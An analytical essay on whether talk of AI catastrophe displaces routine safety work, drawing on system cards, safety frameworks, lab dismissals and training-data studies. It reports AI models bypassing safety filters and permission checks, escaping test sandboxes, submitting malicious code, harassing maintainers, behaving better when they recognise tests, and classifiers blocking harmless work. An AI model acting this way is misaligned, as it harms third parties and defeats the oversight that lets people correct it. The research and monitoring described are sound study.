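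No comparable record exists for an AI product team. Researchers have found a group of product managers who believe that hype adds to the pressure on them, and solid evidence that such pressure makes testing shallower. They have found less evidence that the doom story affects these teams. Ordinary competition could produce much of the same pressure, and Ville Vakkuri and colleagues had already titled a 2020 study of start-up-like teams "This is just a prototype".

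### Who decides that a product should wait

Engineers and ethics specialists tend to see the product manager as the person who can stop a launch, but the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw their role as upholding rules that senior managers had set. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked the product. If engineers wait for the product manager, and the product manager waits for someone senior or another department, several people can see a worrying test result without anyone acting on it.

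Large organisations have always spread responsibility across many people, though public stories about AI could encourage this. Smith and colleagues trace it to unclear rules and a lack of incentives. In their survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like, compared with 46% who lacked resources or tools. One interviewee said that many people don't know what to test or why they need to.

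Company policies on generative AI seem to help. In the survey, respondents whose companies had one had about 14 times the odds of doing red teaming. The difference in likelihood is smaller. For example, if 5% of respondents without a policy did red teaming, 14.44 times the odds would mean that about 43% of those with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share. But companies that already test thoroughly are also likely to write policies, so a new policy at a careless company might achieve far less.

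### Upkeep that nobody rewards

Safety tests need maintenance, but few people have a reason to do it. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks (standard sets of prompts with a scoring method) on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health.

A benchmark can go out of date in several ways. Developers may train new models on its published prompts, so that a good score shows only that the model has seen the answers. Every model may score near the top, or the harm may change. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs, which an older set of health prompts would miss.

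All five knew about such problems, but only one regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each set of prompts an expiry date and treated the work as a recurring cost. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to keep improving his, but he never found out whether anybody was using it, so he lost the incentive. Another would have needed new data that was hard to get. He had already organised repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

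Five people recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media can't represent a profession, but their experience doesn't fit well with a simple crowding-out argument. They worked on present harms, which doom stories are said to draw attention away from, yet they blamed their difficulties on cost and a lack of feedback. People in academia and companies gain more in their careers from creating a new benchmark than from repairing an existing one, and this would be true even if nobody had ever predicted human extinction.

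The interviewees with industry experience said their teams tested products using red teaming, usage logs and user feedback, and kept changing the tests as problems appeared. They didn't use published benchmarks, so counting benchmarks or papers would miss this work. But outsiders can't easily check the internal tests, and employees have some reason to describe them generously.

### What a safety culture requires

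High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology with few serious accidents, even though individual parts are unreliable. Kroll and colleagues describe what these organisations tend to have in common. They value maintenance as well as invention, and they treat small irregularities and near misses as information about the whole system. Many people share the job of watching for danger, but everyone knows who makes the final decision. After a failure, the organisation looks for ways to improve the system before it looks for someone to blame.

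Such organisations have a "preoccupation with failure", which complicates the idea that fear of disaster drives out routine work. Their staff check the valve because they worry about disaster. An AI product team would do the equivalent by asking whether the cold flat was an oddity or an early sign that the feature misreads polite people. A general warning that AI could end humanity won't prompt that question unless somebody connects it to the product.

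Kroll and colleagues caution that managers can't install a safety culture like a piece of software. In experiments on team discussions, for example, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues thought the dissent was only a formality. An official critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision, which the engineers who warned against the Challenger launch did not have.

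Much of this advice comes from studying disasters. Investigators pay less attention to companies that rushed and avoided disaster, so the cases may exaggerate how often haste leads to one. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to test whether popular remedies, such as standard documentation for datasets, reduce risk in practice.

Their most useful example, from the technology industry, is the "error budget" used by site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The rule works because leaders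 accept it before they know which launch it will delay.

Downtime costs a company money, so its leaders are willing to commit to limits on it. A badly ranked repair request mostly hurts a tenant, while the landlord pays for the software. The firm could still decide before launch that if the feature ranks more than two emergencies too low in a month, the team will stop adding to the feature until the cause is fixed. Its sales director would have to agree in advance, and she might need pressure from a law or a demanding customer to do so.

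## What catastrophe talk does to routine work at frontier labs

If the doom story crowds out routine safety work anywhere, it should do so at frontier labs. Many of their leaders and researchers take extinction seriously, and the labs have set up rules, teams and tests to prevent it. The labs also sell products that people use to write code, ask about symptoms or talk when they are upset, so they have plenty of ordinary faults to fix too.

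### From training data to incident report

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on biology and computer security, is only for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report of more than 200 pages, describes how the company tried to make the model safe.

The work started with the training data, which came from public websites, private datasets and text that other models had written. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and skips pages that need a password. The company then trained the model further to act as an assistant with the values in its constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. It also kept a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which lets testers see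 what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Testers next tried to make the model misbehave, using single harmful requests and long conversations that covered child safety, suicide, eating disorders, political bias and elections. They also tested prompt injection by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent would read, to see whether it would obey an attacker instead of its user. In the tests of everyday harm, the model rarely refused harmless requests, but it responded badly to single harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the responses, but a company that builds its own product on the model would have to write its own instructions.

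The tests for dangerous capabilities follow Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic also tested how much the model could speed up AI research. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests, with consistent findings.

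Fable 5.1 has classifiers, automatic filters that block risky requests about biology and hacking. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic set a wide safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. For the newer version released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a softer method that passes many flagged requests to a less capable model. Customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

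Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. Anthropic rated that incident low severity and published it.

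Most of these steps would be familiar to a team that sells software to landlords. The main additions are the weapons-related tests and the filters based on them.

### What a page count can show

The card has five chapters on safety, which run to 125 pages. (It has another 27 pages on the model's own welfare and 40 on its capabilities.)

| Chapter | Pages | Share of the safety chapters |
|---|---|---|
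| Catastrophic-risk tests under the framework | 31 | 25% |
| Hacking ability and safeguards | 14 | 11% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 14% |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 13 | 10% |
| Alignment | 49 | 39% |

Everyday harm seems to get little attention. Its chapter is shorter than the one on the model's welfare. Chemical and biological tests take up 16 pages, compared with three for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating.

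But the longest chapter, on alignment, could count as covering either catastrophic or everyday risk. Its tests cover whether the model could escape monitoring, which matters a great deal if AI might one day seize control. They also cover whether it invents facts, ignores limits that a user has set, or says it has finished a job when it hasn't. If alignment and hacking both count as catastrophic risk, catastrophe takes up 94 of the 125 pages, or 75%. Moving only the alignment chapter to the everyday category cuts that share to 36%.

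OpenAI released a new model two days later, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance. The card spends about nine pages on harmful requests, health and factual errors, and 51 on alignment and whether people can tell what the model is doing from its written reasoning. The assessment of extreme dangers only starts on page 71.

Page counts reflect what a company chose, or was required, to explain. Anthropic can report a bias test it has run on many models in a table and a paragraph, while a new exercise with biologists needs a long description. The law also affects how much space each risk gets, because California's SB 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose models require companies to document the gravest risks. A three-page section on suicide could be based on months of work with clinicians or on a script that runs overnight.

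Comparing successive cards from one company would be more useful. The health chapter in OpenAI's September card had two parts, a general test called HealthBench and a set of simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, adds a third, MentalHealthBench. This means OpenAI reported more testing of an everyday harm a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation had filled the news with talk of extinction. The news coverage evidently didn't stop OpenAI from adding the test, though it probably didn't prompt the addition either, since OpenAI had probably been preparing the test for more than a month.

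In November, OpenAI moved its assessment of extreme dangers close to the front of the system card for GPT-6.2. This changes what people read first, and a critic could call it a sign of the company's priorities, but we can't tell from it whether anyone stopped testing health advice.

### Catastrophe tools that catch ordinary faults

Frontier safety frameworks exist largely because people feared catastrophe. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Companies then needed staff to run the tests and outsiders such as METR to check them.

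OpenAI's Astra is the clearest example of how these frameworks can affect a customer's ordinary problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company tightened its controls on training and testing. It then decided that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and set tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. It also monitored every task in which the model used tools, with alerts sent to a person who could stop the work.

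OpenAI then built a similar monitoring system for its customers, covering all of their work in which Astra uses tools. The company says this takes significant computing power. The system looks for misaligned behaviour, which can include deleting someone's files or making an unauthorised purchase. If it catches those faults, a rule about extreme danger will have led to everyday safety work that customers didn't have before.

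The doom story doesn't explain all of this, though. An AI company whose agents have just broken into another company has to respond, whatever it thinks about extinction. In a post before the launch, OpenAI also said that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Those safeguards already protected customers, but engineers had turned them off in the test environment. Testing for extreme dangers therefore contributed to an ordinary security failure.

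One tool can also serve both purposes. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to look for ways past the model's refusals on biological, violent and hacking requests. OpenAI uses the same approach to train models against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material could make an office assistant send private emails to a stranger. In OpenAI's tests of such hidden instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% for the previous model to 0.21% for Astra, a reduction by a factor of about 18.

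Tests with biologists can find ordinary faults too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card. The card describes an exercise in which 16 people worked on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one about rare earths. Most said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But they also had trouble with the product and its tools, and the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated small variations on existing work, faults that would also matter to a student writing a literature review.

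If all 32 people used the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 person-hours. Most of that time can't have come from routine safety work, since a virus specialist wouldn't otherwise have been doing that work. But the Anthropic staff who designed the exercise and read the results might have built a better test of medical advice instead.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. To limit misuse, the lab had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

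Few other safety measures have figures that isolate their effect so clearly. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the filtering, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the increase. It also doubled the share of the test's tasks that the model failed, from about 9.5% to 19%. Despite this reduction, the new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, presumably because general skill at coding and reasoning carries over to breaking into systems.

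Checking training data is everyday safety work. To remove instructions for cyberattacks, a team first has to sort its data by content, and the same sorting could turn up private records or mislabelled text. Moonshot's figures measure what the model can do, not how anyone spent their time, so they don't show whether the company used the sorting in that way.

Criminals already use AI to break into computers, which is reason enough to filter the data even without the doom story. But filtering can make ordinary protection harder, because people who repair software need to know how attackers get in. A model trained on the filtered data may be worse at finding a security flaw in a shop's payment page. Anthropic's filters cause a similar problem when they block harmless security work.

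Moonshot had an extra reason to act early because it released the model for anyone to download on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). A company can't watch what people do with copies on their own machines, so it has to do more of its safety work before release.

### What the frameworks leave out

The argument that catastrophe talk crowds out routine safety work starts with what the companies' safety frameworks cover. Stelling's team scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

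Most of the companies scored close to zero on committing to look for risks nobody had already identified. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This gap also matters for everyday harm, because a tester who is free to follow up on anything odd might notice that lonely users have stopped talking to their friends, which a tester assigned to check for help with weapons may not look for.

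Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. They recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, had also led the paper that proposed the standard. Because their subject was catastrophic risk, a lab could run an excellent programme on emotional dependence without raising its score.

OpenAI's framework now tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the November model as High for biological and chemical weapons, Critical for hacking, and High for AI self-improvement. Emotional dependence and false medical advice have no such ratings.

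OpenAI trains its models not to encourage any user to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with them. For users who are or seem to be under 18, it also forbids romantic role play and trains the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenagers, including emotional reliance. OpenAI also runs HealthBench, a test for health. Nineteen days after the release, it had to correct the published figures because it had set up the test wrongly.

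These harms have no published threshold that requires a response. When Astra reached Critical on hacking, staff had to stop work that didn't meet the new requirements. The framework requires nothing similar after a poor score on emotional reliance. Such a score might still stop a release, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved at work, but outsiders can't tell in advance how bad the score would have to be.

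When Anthropic released a model in September, the model's responses to single harmful requests had become somewhat worse. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" after incidents in hacking tests. Neither change stopped the release, so it doesn't look like neglect of everyday harm alone.

The thresholds for extreme dangers are also less firm than they sound. Mowshowitz accepts most of Anthropic's conclusions but complains that the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes". He wants to know which result in the biology tests would have crossed the next threshold. Stelling's team found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development. Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger closer to everyday life than a new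 virus. The unrestricted version of the September model scored within that threshold's range, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people.

A threshold for emotional dependence would have to differ from one for weapons. No single conversation proves that a product is harmful, so a company would need to track how often the harm occurs. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 becomes dependent on it in a damaging way, that is 10,000 people. The company could agree to suspend new features above a certain rate, much as engineers do when an online service has used up its allowance of downtime. It would first have to measure dependence, which is harder than timing an outage.

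The law may widen the difference between the two kinds of harm. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and her colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A manager with one spare employee has a good reason to assign that person to the promises that carry a fine, but the fine also gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague. California's rules on companion chatbots and suicide encourage work on everyday harms, but they cover only one kind of product and one danger.

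### A wider idea of what to check

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI want outside checks to cover everyday harm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts inspect frontier labs roughly as accountants inspect a company's books. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The paper also mentions failures such as false medical information.

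Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, contributed to the paper, as did people from METR and Apollo Research. Contributors didn't have to agree with every claim. Even so, the proposal suggests that people who fear catastrophe also see addiction and bad advice as their concern.

The proposed auditors would study the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence an audit could provide. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest aren't yet possible. They recommend that the leading labs move soon to the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them.

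Some contributors work for organisations that already test models and could gain from demand for audits. Two of them, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also helped to score the frameworks, so the two papers aren't fully independent. Until companies agree to audits this broad, the proposal is evidence of its supporters' priorities, not of the labs' practices.

The weak frameworks also seem to fit the rival explanation, commercial pressure, better than the idea that companies have sacrificed routine work to prevent extinction. Companies consumed by fear of catastrophe should have good rules about it, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies judge their own risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. This evidence isn't conclusive,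 because a company with low scores on paper may still spend heavily on tests.

### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

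Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI says the researchers handled information improperly, and Korbak says that sharing it with an outside evaluator was part of the work. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but neither side describes a team that lost time for routine tests because the company was preoccupied with extinction.

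David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim but doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can stop one bad release and still have a poor culture.

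Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, told the doom story himself. He also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He complained that the companies took the danger too lightly, and he saw the prospect of extinction as a reason for more caution.

In the published accounts, none of these five people blames a shortage of safety work on doom talk or on promises of abundance, although those promises could be behind some of the hurry. The three dismissed researchers blame the company's interests, and Robinson blames its culture. These explanations fit commercial pressure and secrecy better than the idea that stories about AI crowd out safety work.

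The evidence is weaker than it looks because these former employees are not the people most likely to notice crowding out. They worked on safety at companies preoccupied with advanced AI, or worried about its worst dangers. An engineer who handles reports of bad medical advice, and who saw two colleagues reassigned to the weapons tests, might give a different account, but her resignation probably wouldn't make the news.

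Such disputes can also reduce routine work because someone who resigns over fears of extinction takes their knowledge of the company's tests with them, including the routine ones. Whoever took over from Robinson inherited a report that covered teenagers and health advice as well as weapons. If the dismissals also make other employees nervous about speaking to outside testers, ordinary faults could stay hidden along with dangerous ones. The doom story might have contributed to the loss of knowledge, since it gave Coxon his reason to leave, but employees' reluctance to speak would come from how the company treats disagreement.

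### What outsiders have not been able to watch

Researchers have published more than 100 interview studies of responsible AI work in industry, but hardly any independent fieldwork has been done inside frontier labs. Most of what the public knows about daily safety work there comes from the companies' own reports and from people who left in anger, and both have reasons to be selective. Brundage and colleagues write that the details of how these companies build, test and protect their systems are largely hidden from outsiders, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

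Outsiders can learn about the pace of work when a company lets them. Mowshowitz cites a November METR report that estimated AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. A similar study could estimate how many hours go into catastrophe testing and how many into fixing problems users report. It could also show where the testers came from and whether anyone took over their old jobs.

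The auditors Brundage and colleagues envision would have much of the access this requires. They could interview staff, read records of decisions and see how a company divides its computing power. If those records showed that the team for medical errors shrank in the month when the team for biological weapons grew, an auditor could ask the manager why she moved people.

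## Where the comparison between connected devices and frontier AI holds and fails

No auditor has published an answer to that question, so the closest fieldwork on how developers work amid stories of peril and promise is still VIRT-EU's study of device makers. Those developers postponed ethical decisions or left them to others, and mostly blamed a lack of money and time. The study didn't show that the stories themselves had any effect. Its findings apply best to small firms that build products on other companies' AI models, and least well to the labs that make the models.

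| Feature | Device start-ups, 2016–2018 | Frontier labs, 2026 | Does the IoT finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells the stories | Journalists and large companies | The labs' own leaders and staff | Mostly not |
| Money and staff | Little of either | Vast capital and paid safety teams | Only the conflict with product goals |
| Law | One broad privacy law with a known start date | Several laws and bills, many about catastrophe | Yes, though for different risks |
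| Severe harm | Mostly anticipated | Partly observed in tests | No |
| Tasks that serve both remote and present risks | Few | Many, such as monitoring | No |
| Effect of the stories on the product | None | Possible, through training data | No counterpart |

### Who tells the stories

Ustek-Spilda and colleagues attributed the talk of peril and promise to technology reporting, but some of the talk of promise came from the industry itself. In their longer study, they mention that talk of "connected worlds" had spread through large companies, citing Cisco. But a three-person sensor company had no say in what Cisco predicted, and could read an alarming article without changing its plans.

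At a frontier lab, the chief executive often tells both the doom and utopia stories and sets the budget, so an engineer may have to act on the doom story whether or not she believes it.

This makes it hard for either side to use the IoT evidence. Device makers neglected some routine work, but that doesn't mean AI labs do. The stories had no visible effect among device makers, but they could still have one at the labs, where the people who tell them have far more control over how everyone spends their working time.

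IoT developers who hoped technology would sort itself out left problems for a later version, and engineers at AI labs could easily develop the same habit of leaving faults for the next model. Nobody has done the fieldwork to show how often this happens.

### What money changes

People generally expected most start-ups to fail within two years of launch, and Ustek-Spilda and colleagues wondered whether this uncertainty led people in start-ups to treat ethics differently from people at large companies. The big companies of the time could afford to set up ethics boards, although some soon dissolved them.

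A frontier lab can pay for work that no start-up could attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet.

A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three of the cases. Staff then discovered a batch the search had missed, found the fourth case in it, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for an AI model to review. A person reading one a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read them all.

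However, a large budget doesn't ensure that safety work gets priority. One IoT designer told the researchers that Google had hired an ethicist and then fired him because "he asked too many difficult questions" and slowed down innovation. The anecdote is second-hand, but it describes a conflict between ethical scrutiny and speed that more money can't remove. Even if a lab can afford a safety test that a start-up may have to skip, it can still ignore the result.

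### What the law tells companies to do

Under the GDPR, device makers worked on the problem specified in the law, though some did little more than comply. This part of the IoT evidence probably applies to frontier labs.

The two cases differ in the harms their laws address. The GDPR concerned an everyday harm, so compliance usually meant routine work such as encrypting customer records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are about catastrophic risk, so a lab that concentrates on compliance will put more effort into preventing catastrophes. If the doom story helped pass those laws, it could crowd out routine safety work through the lab's legal department, even if no engineer there believes it.

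Device makers also knew when the GDPR would take effect, whereas labs in late 2026 face a collection of state laws, European duties that may come later than planned, and federal bills that may never pass. The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and what companies must disclose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu said in August that one of the incidents made passing it more urgent, according to Forkast.

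A lab can respond to this uncertainty by waiting, as some IoT developers did, or by doing the work that nearly any future rule would require, such as keeping good logs and recording incidents. This work would protect its customers whichever bill passes.

### Harm that testers have already seen

The dangers of connected devices were mostly predictions, along with some ordinary scandals such as the hacked CloudPets toys. Nobody had seen a connected device do anything that suggested a threat to humanity, whereas frontier models have now behaved in tests in ways that resemble part of the doom story.

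In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

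In the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task in a simulator with no internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary from which the model resumed its work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

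After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Across 100 other simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested sometimes attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do. A more capable model with the same tendency might therefore succeed more often.

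These results support part of the doom story. MIRI argues that a system trained to finish difficult jobs will keep going despite obstacles, and Mythos 5 kept going despite clear information that it should stop. But it was pursuing the task its testers had set, and the experiments don't show that it had a goal of its own or wanted to escape human control. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking challenges, so they don't claim that models behave this way elsewhere. They suspect that training rewards models for reasoning their way past objections, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training they needed to test this.

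It is also hard to tell whether models are improving. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in the 100 scenarios, but they also recognised more often that they were in an alignment test, which may be the only reason they behaved better.

Once testers have seen a feared behaviour, studying it becomes routine work. Someone has to write scenarios, rerun them on each new model, read the transcripts and repair the test environment. Device companies could find almost nothing to test in a story about human extinction, so the IoT evidence doesn't apply here.

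The incident also showed that everyday safety work was lacking. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Afterwards AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and began to add real-time monitoring to its tests, according to iTnews. AISI exists to study the dangers of advanced AI, yet it had neglected an ordinary precaution, though nothing suggests that its concern with those dangers was the reason.

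The two kinds of harm can also be hard to separate outside a laboratory. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was harassment, a present harm, but it would also concern someone worried about loss of control, because an AI system had tried to coerce a person who had blocked it.

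### When one task serves two purposes

The more that work on remote and present risks overlaps, the less one has to displace the other. Suppose a team spends all of its 100 weekly hours on routine safety work, and its managers ask it to spend 40 of them on preventing catastrophes. If the two kinds of work have nothing in common, routine work loses 40 hours. But if 30 of those hours go into a monitoring system that also catches deleted files and unauthorised purchases, routine work loses only 10.

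Everyday safety work and work on catastrophic risk often overlap at frontier labs because both depend on knowing what a model did. In its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed how well the model kept to its developers' aims and disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Correcting such errors would help customers as well as people who fear a catastrophe.

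A lab that depends on one monitor for both kinds of risk could also miss both at once if the monitor has a blind spot. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, in which the model had justified its actions as acceptable.

The trade-off remains when people are scarce. An engineer who spends the week reading transcripts of attempted break-ins can't also read complaints about medical advice. Outside specialists wouldn't otherwise be doing routine work, but they still need engineers to build and run their tests.

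Computing time can also run short. The 100 scenarios took 3,300 runs across the eight models. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached its limit of a million tokens (fragments of words) in 153 of its 200 runs. A lab can't rerun the tests for bias or health advice on computers that are busy with tests like these.

When a lab does have to choose, the usual way of comparing risks could favour work on catastrophic risks. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues complain that ethical calculations become unmanageable when they include both mundane and existential problems. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Few bug fixes could match that, even if the one in a million is a guess. A manager who relies on this calculation may move every spare engineer to catastrophe tests, unless the lab has already reserved some hours for routine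 work.

Device makers couldn't do much about extinction, so trying to prevent it didn't compete with their routine safety work. At an AI lab it could, and this is the most plausible way for the doom story to crowd out routine work there. The IoT fieldwork provides no evidence on whether this happens.

### Stories as training data

News coverage doesn't change how a connected fridge works, but what people write about AI may affect how a language model behaves, because the model learns from internet text that includes news, fiction and research papers about AI. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of deceitful AI will behave the same way, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

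Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 550 billion tokens.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of hostile machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

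The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. They had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and kept back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect extended to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions used for the documents | Questions kept back |
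|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents in which AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised harmful choices by only six percentage points on questions that closely matched the documents, and not at all on the others. The model with the worst result scored close to the 50% expected from picking at random.

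Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed far more than doom stories. It flagged 9.3% of the original training data, including much ordinary writing about AI. The lower rates of harmful choices therefore can't be attributed specifically to removing predictions of extinction.

Examples of good conduct made by far the biggest difference. Many of them openly discuss danger, since they describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The results are therefore a poor argument for asking people to stop writing about AI risk. A developer who accepts the results would do better to add more of these examples than to delete the warnings.

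The models then went through post-training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant. When a prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra bad examples now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct later.

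The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that labs now use to improve reasoning by rewarding models for correct answers.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea with a larger model and that kind of training. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained two copies on 230,000 of the artificial documents, one with good examples and the other with bad ones. They gave a third copy no extra documents, then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

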